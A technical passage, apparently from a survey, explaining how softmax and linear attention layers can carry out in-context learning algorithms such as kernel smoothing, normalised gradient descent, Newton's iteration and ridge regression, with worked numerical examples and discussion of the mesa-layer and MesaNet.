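For the query (0, 1), the scores are 0 and 1, the weights are 0.269 and 0.731, and the prediction is $0.269 \cdot 2 + 0.731 \cdot 3 = 2.73$. The right answer is 1, and one step of linear attention gave 1.5. No other scores could give 1, because a softmax average of these labels always lies between 2 and 3. The output projection could multiply the average by 0.37 to give 1, but the prediction for (1, 0) would then be 0.92 instead of 2.

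Later layers average residuals, which can be negative, so a stack of softmax layers can in principle predict values outside the range of the labels, but it still fails in this example. Both context inputs have a first coordinate of 1, so the first coordinate of the query adds the same amount to both scores, and the division cancels it. The network therefore makes the same prediction for the query (0, 1) as for the context input (1, 1), at least while its layers leave the inputs unchanged. With a step size of 1, its prediction for the query is 2.73 after one layer and 2.79 after two, and it converges to 3, the label of (1, 1).

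One softmax layer is a form of kernel smoothing, which in its standard version predicts

$$\hat y = \frac{\sum_i y_i\, K(x_i, x)}{\sum_i K(x_i, x)} .$$

Statisticians usually choose a Gaussian kernel, which depends on the distance between the inputs. The exponential kernel gives the same weights as the Gaussian if all context inputs have the same length. Otherwise, it gives longer inputs more weight than the Gaussian does. In the example, a Gaussian kernel of width 1 would give weights of 0.378 and 0.622 and a prediction of 2.62.

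Kernel smoothing fits a constant near each query. The prediction is the number $c$ that minimises $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i K(x_i, x)(y_i - c)^2$. The second derivative of this loss is $\sum_i K(x_i, x)$, so a gradient step from $c = 0$ with a step size of one over that sum lands exactly on the minimum. Dividing by the normaliser therefore applies the ideal step size for fitting a constant, but the labels here vary linearly with the inputs.

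### A different step size at every point

Cheng and colleagues compare a softmax layer with a functional gradient step on the squared error. If $K$ is the exponential kernel, the layer computes

$$f_{\ell+1}(x) = f_\ell(x) + r\,\tau(x) \sum_{i=1}^N \big(y_i - f_\ell(x_i)\big)\,K(x_i, x), \qquad \tau(x) = \frac{1}{\sum_j K(x_j, x)} .$$

The only difference is the factor $\tau(x)$. The formula is exact at every depth and for any data, but the result is no longer ordinary gradient descent, because $\tau$ varies with the input and so changes the direction in which the function moves.

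The normaliser makes the descent more stable. Let $G$ be the matrix of kernel values between the context inputs and $D$ the diagonal matrix of its row sums. Each layer multiplies the residuals by $I - r D^{-1} G$. The entries of $D^{-1}G$ are positive and each row sums to 1, so its largest eigenvalue is 1. None of its eigenvalues is negative, because $K$ is a kernel. Any $r$ between 0 and 2 therefore keeps the descent stable for every prompt. Without the normaliser, the upper limit on $r$ is $2/\lambda_{\max}(G)$, which usually shrinks as the prompt gets longer.

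With the normaliser, however, the descent can end at a different function. For the pairs 1 → 1 and −1 → 1 from the previous section, a softmax layer with $r = 1$ predicts 1 for every query. The residuals are then zero, so further layers change nothing. Without the normaliser, the prediction for the query 2 converges to 2.44, which is Bayes-optimal if the labels come from a Gaussian process with the exponential kernel. The faster convergence and the different final function both fit the conjecture by Cheng and colleagues that softmax attention needs fewer steps but uses the examples less efficiently.

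Their theorem about critical points of the training loss doesn't require a kernel, so it also covers softmax attention. If the data is suitably symmetric and the layers leave the inputs unchanged, then at some critical points the layers perform this update with the inverse input covariance in the attention scores.

### An adaptive learning rate for classification

Dragutinović and colleagues apply the same idea to their functional gradient step on the cross-entropy loss, which gives the class probabilities $\mathrm{softmax}\big(\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i K(x_i, x)\big)$. They choose a Gaussian kernel of width $\sigma$, $K(x_i, x) = e^{-\lVert x_i - x \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}$, and assume that all inputs have length 1, which they consider reasonable because most transformers use layer normalisation. The squared distance is then $2 - 2x_i^\top x$, so the kernel equals $e^{x_i^\top x/\sigma^2}$ up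 to a constant factor. Now let the learning rate depend on the query:

$$\eta(x) = \frac{cN}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert x_j - x \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}} .$$

Substituting this into the first formula cancels the constant factor and leaves

$$\hat y = \mathrm{softmax}\Big( c \sum_{i=1}^N y_i\, \frac{e^{x_i^\top x/\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{x_j^\top x/\sigma^2}} \Big) .$$

The inner fraction is softmax attention. The weights are the same as in the linear cross-entropy step, except that $\sigma^{-2} I_x$ replaces $I_x$ in the key-query product and $c$ replaces $\eta/N$ in $P W_V$.

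Dragutinović and colleagues call $\eta(x)$ a context-adaptive learning rate. It is small where many context inputs surround the query and large where there are few. Suppose one query has three close neighbours, all of class A, while another has 12 of class A and 9 of class B. Class A leads by three neighbours in both cases. With a fixed learning rate that adds 0.5 to a class's score for each neighbour, both queries get a probability of 0.82 for A. With the adaptive rate, each class's score instead depends on its share of the neighbours. For $c = 3$, the probability of A is 0.95 for the first query and 0.61 for the second, which better reflects the evidence.

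The construction exactly reproduces one cross-entropy gradient step from zero for any labels, provided the inputs have length 1. However, $\eta(x)$ depends on the query, so no single updated model applies to all queries. Calling the construction gradient descent is therefore partly a choice of words, and the formula could equally well be described as kernel smoothing of the labels followed by a softmax.

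To see whether training produces these weights, Dragutinović and colleagues used prompts with 100 points on the unit sphere. They labelled each point by the nearest of five random class vectors, which were hidden from the network, with 20 points per class. In five dimensions, a trained softmax layer and the formula, with the best $c$ and $\sigma$ from a grid search, had almost the same loss on each test prompt. In ten dimensions the two differed slightly, probably because training had not finished. Some trained layers instead attended to the most distant examples and ruled out their classes, which the formula with positive constants doesn't describe.

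Softmax attention did better than linear attention on this task, and two further models help to explain why. In softmax attention with the kernel width fixed at $\sigma^2 = 1$, the adaptive learning rate made little difference. Kernel gradient descent with a tuned width and one learning rate for all queries was about as accurate as full softmax attention, but it had a higher loss because it was less confident. Raising its learning rate would have made it more confident in both its right and wrong answers. The accuracy therefore came mainly from the kernel width, and the normaliser adjusted the confidence.

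They also tested this directly in two dimensions. They selected 3,996 prompts with unevenly spread points and placed the query in either the densest or the sparsest region. The best learning rate differed between the two cases, so a fixed rate had to be a compromise, while the adaptive rate could suit both.

### Dividing the gradient by the loss

For the exponential loss, the normaliser is exactly what the algorithm needs. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* considers labels of +1 and −1 and a classifier that predicts the sign of $w^\top x$. Write $z_i = y_i x_i$, so that $w^\top z_i$ is positive when the classifier gets pair $i$ right. The in-context loss and its gradient are

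$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N e^{-w^\top z_i}, \qquad \nabla L(w) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N e^{-w^\top z_i}\, z_i .$$

Both contain the same exponentials, so dividing one by the other gives a softmax:

$$-\frac{\nabla L(w)}{L(w)} = \sum_{i=1}^N \frac{e^{-w^\top z_i}}{\sum_j e^{-w^\top z_j}}\; z_i .$$

A softmax layer computes the right-hand side if its scores are $-w^\top z_i$ and its values are the $z_i$. The context tokens are $(z_i, 0)$, and the last token, $(0, w_0)$, holds the starting weights. In block notation, the layer needs

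$$(W_K^\top W_Q)_{11} = 0, \qquad (W_K^\top W_Q)_{12} = -I, \qquad (P W_V)_{21} = \alpha I ,$$

with the other blocks of $P W_V$ equal to zero. Adding the old token then gives

$$w_{\ell+1} = w_\ell - \alpha\, \frac{\nabla L(w_\ell)}{L(w_\ell)} .$$

This is one step of normalised gradient descent. The usual version divides by the length of the gradient, but dividing by the loss is common in the theory of classification. The lower two blocks of $W_K^\top W_Q$ can take any values because they multiply the weight slots of the context tokens. These slots hold the same vector in every token, so the blocks add the same amount to every score, and the softmax cancels it.

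The theorem holds exactly at any depth, with one attention head per layer and no assumptions about the context. It assumes that the tokens already contain $z_i$, but a small feed-forward network can compute $y_i x_i$ exactly from an ordinary pair if the inputs are bounded. The theorem covers only the exponential loss, despite the paper's title. For the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-w^\top z_i})$, the gradient gives pair $i$ the weight $1/(1 + e^{w^\top z_i})$, and dividing by the loss doesn't turn these weights into a softmax.

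For example, let (1, 0) have the label +1 and (1, 1) the label −1, so that $z_1 = (1, 0)$ and $z_2 = (-1, -1)$. Starting from zero with $\alpha = 1$, the first layer gives each pair a weight of 0.5 and moves $w$ to $(0, -0.5)$. The first pair now has the smaller $w^\top z_i$, so the second layer gives it a weight of 0.622 and moves $w$ to $(0.245, -0.878)$, which classifies both pairs correctly. The attention weights soon settle near 0.6 and 0.4, and every further layer adds about $(0.2, -0.4)$ to $w$.

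The direction of $w$ therefore approaches that of $(1, -2)$, which is the maximum-margin direction. Among weight vectors of length 1, the one in this direction has the largest value for the smallest $w^\top z_i$. The distance between the two directions is 0.10 after four layers and 0.02 after 20. Whenever a linear classifier can separate the classes, a 2021 theorem by Ji and Telgarsky implies that the distance after $T$ layers is at most of order $\log N / (\alpha T)$. The bound for plain gradient descent falls only like $\log\log T / \log T$, because plain gradient descent does not divide the gradient by the loss, so its steps get shorter as the gradient and the loss shrink together.

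The paper also proves that a single softmax layer trained to imitate one step of plain gradient descent on the exponential loss converges to the weights above, with a learning rate close to $\alpha e^{\sigma^2/2}$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate of the step it imitates. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs with variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate, random vectors of length 1 for the starting vector $w_0$ and the true weight vector, and at least on the order of $d^2$ context pairs. The paper concludes that transformers may learn algorithms that differ from the one they are taught.

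High dimensionality makes this result less surprising. A random $w_0$ is almost orthogonal to the true weight vector, so $w_0^\top z_i$ is nearly Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, and the loss at $w_0$ is close to $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ in every prompt. Dividing the gradient by the loss and multiplying it by $\alpha e^{\sigma^2/2}$ therefore gives nearly the same step as the teacher's. The softmax layer always performs this division, and training finds the constant that compensates for it.

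The difference appears when the layer runs repeatedly, because the loss then falls below its starting value. On prompts with 500 pairs, including Laplace and uniform inputs, the looped layer stayed close to normalised descent and found the true direction faster than plain gradient descent. The researchers also trained a 20-loop network from scratch to output the true direction, without training it to imitate gradient descent. Its weights developed the same block pattern, which is stronger evidence that training can find this algorithm.

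### Long contexts

With enough data of the right kind, softmax and linear attention agree. Suppose the tokens are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, and let $p = W_K^\top W_Q\, e_{N+1}$, so that token $i$ has the score $e_i^\top p$. As the context grows, averages over the tokens approach expectations:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N e_i \exp(e_i^\top p) \to \exp\!\big(\tfrac{1}{2} p^\top \Sigma p\big)\, \Sigma p, \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \exp(e_i^\top p) \to \exp\!\big(\tfrac{1}{2} p^\top \Sigma p\big) .$$

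Their quotient is $\Sigma p$, which is also the limit of linear attention divided by $N$. The normaliser therefore removes exactly the factor that made the exponential nonlinear.

*Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* proves a more general version for elliptical distributions, which are linear transformations of distributions that look the same from every direction. The limit is $\gamma\,\Sigma p$, where $\gamma$ is a positive number that can depend on the query. If the keys and query vectors contain the inputs and the values contain the labels, the output approaches $\gamma\,\Sigma_{yx}\, x$, where $\Sigma_{yx}$ is the covariance between labels and inputs. Up to the scale $\gamma$, this is the prediction after one gradient step from zero weights on the expected squared error. The result is exact only in the limit, and it requires the token sequence to be stationary and ergodic, which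 roughly means that its statistics don't drift and a long enough context reveals them.

The zero mean also matters, because for Gaussian tokens with any other mean, the softmax adds the average label to every prediction. This is part of the problem in the two-point example, where the labels average 2.5.

For tokens without heavy tails, the expected squared distance between the softmax average and its limit is at most of order $\tau_\alpha \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/N$. Here $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the token variances, and $\tau_\alpha$ measures how strongly tokens depend on each other (it is 1 if they are independent). This bound requires the variance of the scores across the context to be at most 1, which rules out queries that are far from the data. Suppose each input is a number drawn from a standard Gaussian, each label equals its input, and the query is 5. The limit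 is 5, but only about one label in 3.5 million is larger than 5. Among 100 examples, the largest label is typically about 2.5, and the softmax average cannot exceed it.

The paper extends the result to several layers by assuming that the approximation holds at every position. This assumption can't hold near the start of the prompt, because the paper's causal mask leaves tokens there with few others to attend to. In a test with eight layers of hand-set weights, 16 input dimensions and noise-free labels, the predictions approached those of eight gradient steps as the prompts got longer, and were close with a few hundred examples.

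However, the test used a step size of 0.01 and input variances between 0.25 and 1. Eight such steps cover at most 8% of the distance to the true weights, and a single step of size 0.08 gives nearly the same result. So the experiment confirms the limit for small updates but hardly tests whether later layers use the residuals correctly.

### Approximating the descent with many heads

In short contexts, the scores can be made so small that the exponential is nearly linear. One head can multiply the scores by a small number $s$ and another by $-s$. The difference between their outputs, divided by $2s$, approaches the covariance between labels and scores. In the two-point example with $s = 0.1$, the heads return 2.525 and 2.475, which gives 0.25. The average label cancels, so the result can lie outside the range of the labels. However, a plain gradient step on this prompt uses the average product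 of label and score, 1.5, without subtracting the means.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention*, instead use very large scores, so that the softmax selects almost a single value. Suppose a layer has to compute a number $m = w^\top x + t$ and cut it off below $a$ and above $b$. They place grid points $g_0, g_1, \dots$ between $a$ and $b$ and look for the one closest to $m$. Since

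$$(m - g_k)^2 = m^2 - 2 m g_k + g_k^2$$

and $m^2$ is the same for every grid point, the closest one has the largest score $2 m g_k - g_k^2$. The layer multiplies these scores by a large number $\beta$ and uses the grid points as values. With the grid 0, 1, 2, 3 and $m = 1.2$, the scores are 0, 1.4, 0.8 and −1.8, and for $\beta = 10$ the output is 1.002. Most of the error comes from the grid. In this case a softer choice is better, because $\beta = 1$ blends neighbouring points and gives 1.21, but the proof relies on sharp selection.

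If $n$ tokens and $H$ heads share the grid, each head handles $n - 2$ points, and the grid error is at most

$$\frac{b - a}{(n-2)\,H} .$$

The error from imperfect selection shrinks exponentially as $\beta$ grows. These clipped linear functions generalise the ReLU, so sums of them can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. Hu and colleagues use these functions to show that multi-head softmax attention can approximate in-context gradient descent, including for ridge regression and generalised linear models such as logistic regression. Their result requires only that inputs and weights are bounded, with no assumptions about how the data were generated.

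This generality requires many heads. To represent a number between −10 and 10 with a grid error of at most 0.01, a layer with 22 tokens needs 100 heads for a single clipped linear function. The heads also look up numbers in a table stored in the weights, rather than comparing the query with the examples to average their labels. The construction therefore proves that softmax attention is flexible enough to perform gradient descent, but gives little reason to expect that training would produce it.

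## Newton's method and closed-form solvers

Least squares also has an exact formula. Write

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^N x_i x_i^\top = N S, \qquad R = \sum_{i=1}^N y_i x_i^\top .$$

If $H$ is invertible, the minimiser is $W^* = R H^{-1}$. For the context pairs (1, 0) → 2 and (1, 1) → 3,

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = (5, 3),$$

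and $R H^{-1} = (2, 1)$, the true weights. Linear attention already computes sums like $H$ and $R$. The difficulty is the inverse, because attention only multiplies and adds.

### Inverting by multiplication

Newton's iteration finds an inverse without dividing. To invert a number $a$, start with a guess $m$ and replace it by $2m - a m^2$. For $a = 4$ and $m = 0.2$, this gives 0.24, then 0.2496, then 0.24999936. The error $1 - am$ falls from 0.2 to 0.04, 0.0016 and 0.0000026, because

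$$1 - a(2m - am^2) = (1 - am)^2 .$$

The matrix version has the same form:

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k H M_k, \qquad I - M_{k+1}H = (I - M_k H)^2 .$$

After $k$ iterations the error is therefore $(I - M_0 H)^{2^k}$. The weights $W_k = R M_k$ have the same error factor, since $W^* - W_k = W^*(I - M_k H)$. For gradient descent from zero, the factor is $(I - \eta S)^k$, with exponent $k$ instead of $2^k$.

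The usual start is $M_0 = \alpha H$. Along an eigenvector of $H$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the initial error is $1 - \alpha\lambda^2$, so the iteration converges if $0 < \alpha < 2/\lambda_{\max}^2$. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* sets $\alpha$ to the upper limit, which can't be right because the error along the top eigenvector would start at −1, become 1 after squaring, and stay there. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) excludes the endpoint.

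In the example, the eigenvalues of $H$ are 2.618 and 0.382, so $\alpha$ must be below 0.29. With $M_0 = 0.2H$, the fraction of the error that remains along the slower eigenvector develops as follows:

| Steps | Newton | Gradient descent, $\eta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 0.0005 | 0.18 |

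Newton's method is less accurate than gradient descent for the first five steps, then increasingly more accurate. It starts slowly because $M_0 = \alpha H$ makes convergence depend on the square of the small eigenvalue. Starting from $M_0 = \frac{1}{2}I$ would avoid this here, and $k$ iterations would then give exactly the same result as $2^k$ gradient steps with $\eta = 1$. But when there are fewer pairs than input dimensions, this choice makes $M_k$ double at every iteration along directions without data, whereas with $M_0 = \alpha H$ it stays at zero there.

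As with GD++, the number of iterations grows like $\log\kappa + \log\log(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the target error. For $\kappa = 100$ and the best constants, Newton's method takes 14 iterations to cut the error to a tenth, and gradient descent takes about 115. Cutting it to a millionth takes 17 iterations of Newton's method or about 690 of gradient descent.

### One iteration per layer

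In Theorem 5.1 of *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, each input token holds only the two vectors $M_k x_j$ and $x_j$, not the matrix $M_k$ itself. The token width is therefore proportional to the input dimension $d$, whereas storing $M_k$ would take $d^2$ entries, or 400 when $d = 20$.

The attention layer uses $M_k x_i$ as both key and value and $-\frac{1}{2}x_j$ as the query vector. Its sum is

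$$-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^N M_k x_i\,(x_i^\top M_k x_j) = -\frac{1}{2} M_k H M_k x_j .$$

The residual connection adds $M_k x_j$. The feed-forward network then doubles the result to complete one iteration, giving $(2M_k - M_k H M_k)\,x_j = M_{k+1}x_j$.

The theorem shows that $k + 8$ layers can perform $k$ iterations. Three layers at the start compute $\alpha H x_j$, and five at the end multiply each $M_k x_i$ by its label, add up the products to get the weight vector, and apply it to the query. The construction applies a ReLU to the attention scores, so two heads with opposite scores are needed to reproduce a plain inner product, using $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$. The proof sketch gives both heads the same value matrix, which would produce $|z|$, so the second head's values need the opposite sign. All context tokens must also be able to attend to each other, because under a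 causal mask each position would have a different $H$.

### Comparing trained layers with iterations

The same paper examines which algorithm trained networks resemble. The researchers trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model in the setup of Garg and colleagues, with 20 input dimensions and up to 40 context pairs. They then froze the network and fitted a new readout to each layer's output to get predictions from every layer.

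The comparison between a layer and an algorithm used the cosine similarity of two vectors, averaged over prompts. One vector held the layer's prediction errors after 1, 2, and so on up to 40 context pairs, and the other held the algorithm's errors after the same numbers of pairs. Each layer was then matched with the number of algorithm steps that gave the highest similarity.

The transformer's errors had a similarity of 0.991 with those of Newton's iteration, 0.957 with gradient descent and 0.806 with online gradient descent. The first two similarities don't distinguish Newton's iteration from gradient descent very well, since any two methods that approach least squares end up with similar errors. The number of steps each method needs to match a given layer is more informative. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. The number of gradient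 descent steps needed to match a layer grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers matched hundreds of steps.

Gradient descent is slow here even though the inputs are uncorrelated. With 40 random inputs in 20 dimensions, the condition number of $H$ is typically well above 10, and with about 20 inputs it is far larger.

Another test used badly conditioned inputs. Half the eigenvalues of the input covariance were 100 and half were 1. Their axes changed with every prompt, so no fixed preconditioner could help. The trained transformer matched 21 Newton iterations, as it had for uncorrelated inputs, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge.

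The researchers claim only that the network runs some second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its gradient. BFGS, another such method, also advanced by a constant number of steps per layer. The network can't be using the weights of Theorem 5.1, since it has a causal mask and covers three iterations per layer instead of one. It does seem to need a width similar to the theorem's. Single-head models with a hidden size of 32 or 64 came close to least squares for 20 input dimensions, and smaller ones did not.

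### Newton with linear attention alone

Giannou and colleagues show that linear attention layers can perform Newton's iteration without a ReLU or a feed-forward network. Their tokens store $M_k$ itself, one column per token, together with the matrix to be inverted and an identity matrix. Two linear attention layers with two heads each and width $4d$ perform one iteration exactly for any square matrix. For a symmetric matrix such as $H$, one layer is enough. An earlier construction, for the looped transformer that runs programs, used 13 layers per iteration.

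For linear regression, this gives $T$ iterations in $T + 3$ layers of width $4d + 3$. The three extra layers build $H$ and do the multiplications that turn the inverse into a prediction. Replacing $H$ with $H + \mu I$ gives ridge regression with penalty $\mu$. This method needs more memory than gradient descent because the tokens have to store the matrices.

Giannou and colleagues also trained linear attention networks with one to six layers on prompts with ten input dimensions and 50 pairs. The predictions lay between those of Newton's iteration and a third-order version,

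$$M_{k+1} = M_k\,\big(3I - 3HM_k + (HM_k)^2\big),$$

which cubes the error at each step. They explain this by counting powers of $H$. A linear attention layer multiplies three copies of its input, so two layers can turn $H$ into $H^9$. Two Newton iterations from $\alpha H$ reach $H^7$, and two third-order iterations reach $H^{17}$.

When one coordinate of the query was moved beyond its training range, the predictions no longer followed a linear function. If the network had run either iteration, its predictions would have stayed linear. One possible reason for the nonlinearity is that the attention has no mask, so the query also contributes a key and a value.

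### Newton's method for logistic regression

In linear regression the curvature of the loss is the same everywhere, so one inverse is enough. Logistic regression, which fits class probabilities, requires a new inverse at every step. Giannou and colleagues take labels of +1 and −1 and the loss

$$f(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \log\big(1 + e^{-y_i w^\top x_i}\big) + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

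Let $p_i = 1/(1 + e^{y_i w^\top x_i})$ be the probability that the current model gives to the wrong class for pair $i$. The Hessian is

$$\nabla^2 f(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N p_i(1 - p_i)\,x_i x_i^\top + \mu I ,$$

so pairs near the decision boundary count most. Newton's method for minimising $f$ multiplies the gradient by the inverse Hessian:

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{2\sqrt{\mu}}{2\sqrt{\mu} + \delta}\,\big(\nabla^2 f(w)\big)^{-1}\nabla f(w), \qquad \delta^2 = \nabla f(w)^\top \big(\nabla^2 f(w)\big)^{-1}\nabla f(w) .$$

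The fraction shortens the step while $w$ is far from the minimum, where a full step could overshoot.

The constructed transformer combines linear attention with ReLU feed-forward networks. The feed-forward networks approximate the $p_i$, the weighted inputs $p_i(1-p_i)x_i$ and the step size. The attention layers run the matrix iteration that inverts the Hessian. One Newton step with an error of at most $\epsilon$ takes $11 + 2k$ layers. Here $k$ is at most $2\log\kappa_f + \log\log B$, where $\kappa_f$ is the largest condition number of the Hessian over all $w$ and $B = (1+\mu)^3/(\epsilon\mu)^2$. The width is of order $d\,(1+\mu)^6/(\epsilon^4\mu^8)$.

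The accumulated error from the individual steps stays bounded. If the inputs have length at most 1 and $\epsilon$ is small enough, the final weights are within a distance of order $\sqrt{\epsilon(1+\mu)/(4\mu)}$ of the minimiser. The number of steps needed grows only like $\log\log(1/\epsilon)$.

The depth is therefore moderate, but the width is very large. For $\mu = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound on the width is about two trillion times $d$, ignoring constant factors. Because of the square root in the final error, making the weights ten times as accurate multiplies this bound by $10^8$.

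With five input dimensions, 26 pairs and a hidden size of 32, transformers trained to output Newton's solution reached a lower loss within a few layers than Newton's method did with 13 layers per step. This suggests that the construction is far from the most efficient way to solve the task.

### Updating the inverse one example at a time

Akyürek and colleagues also gave a solver for ridge regression, whose solution is $R\,(H + \mu I)^{-1}$. Each example adds one matrix $x x^\top$ to $H$, and the Sherman–Morrison formula shows how the inverse changes:

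$$(A + x x^\top)^{-1} = A^{-1} - \frac{A^{-1}x x^\top A^{-1}}{1 + x^\top A^{-1} x} .$$

The denominator is a single number, so the update needs no further matrix inversion. The solver starts from $A = \mu I$, whose inverse is $I/\mu$, and adds the examples one by one.

With $\mu = 1$, the first input (1, 0) changes the inverse from $I$ to

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad\text{and the second input (1, 1) changes it to}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & -0.2 \\ -0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

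Multiplying $R = (5, 3)$ by the last matrix gives the weights (1.4, 0.8). The penalty shrinks them from (2, 1). With $\mu = 0.01$ they would be about (1.99, 1.00).

The transformer performs each update with the elementary operations from the gradient descent chain, plus division for the formula's denominator. Theorem 2 of Akyürek and colleagues shows that a constant number of layers can perform one update, and stacking these groups of layers handles more examples. The result doesn't depend on how well conditioned the data are, but the depth grows with the number of examples. The depth for Newton's iteration depends instead on the condition number and the target accuracy.

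The tokens also have to store the inverse, so the width is proportional to $d^2$. Trained networks needed less width. For inputs with 8 and 16 dimensions, widths of about 16 and 32, respectively, were enough for predictions close to those of ridge regression. The algorithm that most closely matched a trained network's predictions also changed with the network's depth. For single-layer networks it was one step of gradient descent, though it did not match them closely. For networks with two to four layers it was ridge regression, and for those with eight or more it was ordinary least squares.

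### A layer with a built-in solver

The Sherman–Morrison formula also fits naturally with fast weights. If $A_t$ is $\mu I$ plus the sum of $x_i x_i^\top$ over the first $t$ examples, the ridge solution changes according to

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + (y_t - W_{t-1}x_t)\,x_t^\top A_t^{-1} .$$

This is the delta rule with the matrix $A_t^{-1}$ in place of a learning rate. In the example with $\mu = 1$, the first pair gives $W_1 = (1, 0)$. The second pair has a residual of 2 and moves the weights to (1.4, 0.8), as before.

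In their follow-up on sequence prediction, von Oswald and colleagues turned this rule into a new kind of attention layer, the mesa-layer. At every position, it finds the matrix that best maps all keys so far to their values, with a penalty on large entries, and applies it to the query vector:

$$\Big(\sum_{i=1}^t v_i k_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^t k_i k_i^\top + \mu I\Big)^{-1} q_t .$$

The two tokens used earlier to illustrate linear attention had keys (1, 0) and (1, 1) and values 2 and 5. With a tiny penalty, the layer finds the matrix (2, 3), which maps each key to its value and gives 8 for the query (1, 2), where linear attention gave 17. With a very large penalty, the inverse is close to $I/\mu$, and the layer approximates linear attention up to a scale factor.

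The mesa-layer's designers built an optimiser into it, so the layer does not show what ordinary attention does. The name refers to mesa-optimisation, in which training produces an optimiser inside a network. But in the mesa-layer, training determines only the keys, values and query vectors, and so which regression problem the layer solves.

Von Oswald and colleagues also show that ordinary linear attention can approximate the same result over many layers by using the geometric series for an inverse. The error shrinks by a roughly constant factor per layer, rather than squaring at each step as in Newton's iteration.

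On sequences with linear dynamics, one mesa-layer predicted better than six linear attention layers. A network with one softmax layer for copying and one mesa-layer also outperformed the seven-layer softmax transformers. As the transformers got deeper, their performance improved and approached that of the mesa-layer, which the researchers take as support for the view that trained transformers approximate least squares. The support is indirect because least squares is a good method for these tasks whatever the transformers do.

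### MesaNet

The original mesa-layer was impractical for large models. Each inverse depends on the previous one, so the layer has to process tokens one after another, which leaves most of a GPU's capacity unused during training. The layer can also become unstable if it gradually discounts older tokens. Multiplying the old sum by a factor below 1 divides its inverse by that factor, so repeated discounting can make the inverse grow without limit, and it shrinks the penalty toward zero. At 400 million parameters, the layer trained about ten times more slowly than its successor and had about 23% higher perplexity.

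von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, stopped updating the inverse. Their layer keeps two running sums, $R_t$ for values times keys and $H_t$ for keys times keys. At each new token, it multiplies both sums by a forgetting factor $\gamma_t$, then adds $\beta_t v_t k_t^\top$ to the first and $\beta_t k_t k_t^\top$ to the second. The network computes $\gamma_t$ and the writing strength $\beta_t$ from the current token. For each query vector, it then solves the linear equations $(H_t + \Lambda)\,q_t^* = q_t$, in which $\Lambda$ is a trained diagonal penalty, and outputs $R_t q_t^*$.

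The solver is the conjugate gradient method. It improves a guess for $q_t^*$ step by step, choosing each direction so that the new step doesn't undo the progress of earlier ones. In exact arithmetic it would finish in at most 128 steps, one for each dimension of the keys. Its main operation, multiplying $H_t$ by a vector, has the same form as linear attention with the keys also serving as values. The layer can therefore use existing fast code for linear attention and process many positions in parallel.

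Long runs of a repeated token, such as the blanks in computer code, made the equations badly conditioned. For numerical stability, the researchers kept the entries of $\Lambda$ above 0.25 and limited the forgetting factor.

They trained models of about one billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of text, with the same overall architecture for every type of layer and a separately tuned learning rate. Averaged over six text collections, perplexity was 13.79 for MesaNet, 13.87 for Gated DeltaNet, which was the best of the earlier recurrent models, and 14.05 for DeltaNet. MesaNet was about level with a softmax transformer. The results on other tasks varied more:

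| Accuracy (%) | MesaNet | Gated DeltaNet | Softmax transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that needs longer context | 45.0 | 44.8 | 45.5 |
| Recalling facts from the prompt | 41.8 | 39.5 | 52.3 |
| Unscrambling words after 100 examples | 10.1 | 8.9 | 7.0 |

Solving the regression fully gives a small but fairly consistent gain over single delta-rule steps. It doesn't remove the memory limit of a fixed-size matrix. MesaNet predicted the first several hundred tokens of a text better than the transformer, which keeps every key and value, but predicted later tokens less accurately.

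The gain requires roughly $k$ times as many arithmetic operations as linear attention, where $k$ is the number of solver steps. The main experiments used 30 steps. In almost every layer, only one or two heads had equations that became harder to solve as the text grew longer. Stopping the solver once its error was small enough reduced the average to about nine steps without any loss of quality.

The slowdown in practice is smaller than these counts suggest. MesaNet's training speed remained competitive with that of other recurrent models, and during text generation, moving data in and out of memory takes more time than the arithmetic. Von Oswald and colleagues still call the extra computation at inference MesaNet's biggest shortcoming.

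## Lasso, logistic regression and choosing between algorithms

Statisticians use many methods besides least squares and choose between them based on the data. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) shows that one attention layer can take an approximate gradient step on any convex loss with a reasonably smooth derivative. Bai, Chen and colleagues use this step to build transformers that carry out several standard methods, and then others that choose a method to suit the prompt.

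### Building a derivative from ReLU heads

For a linear model with weights $w$, the gradient of a loss $\ell$ on the context is

$$\nabla L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \ell'(w^\top x_i,\, y_i)\,x_i ,$$

where $\ell'$ is the derivative with respect to the prediction. For the squared error $\frac{1}{2}(w^\top x_i - y_i)^2$, this derivative is just the error $w^\top x_i - y_i$, which a linear attention score can compute. For most other losses it is a curved function.

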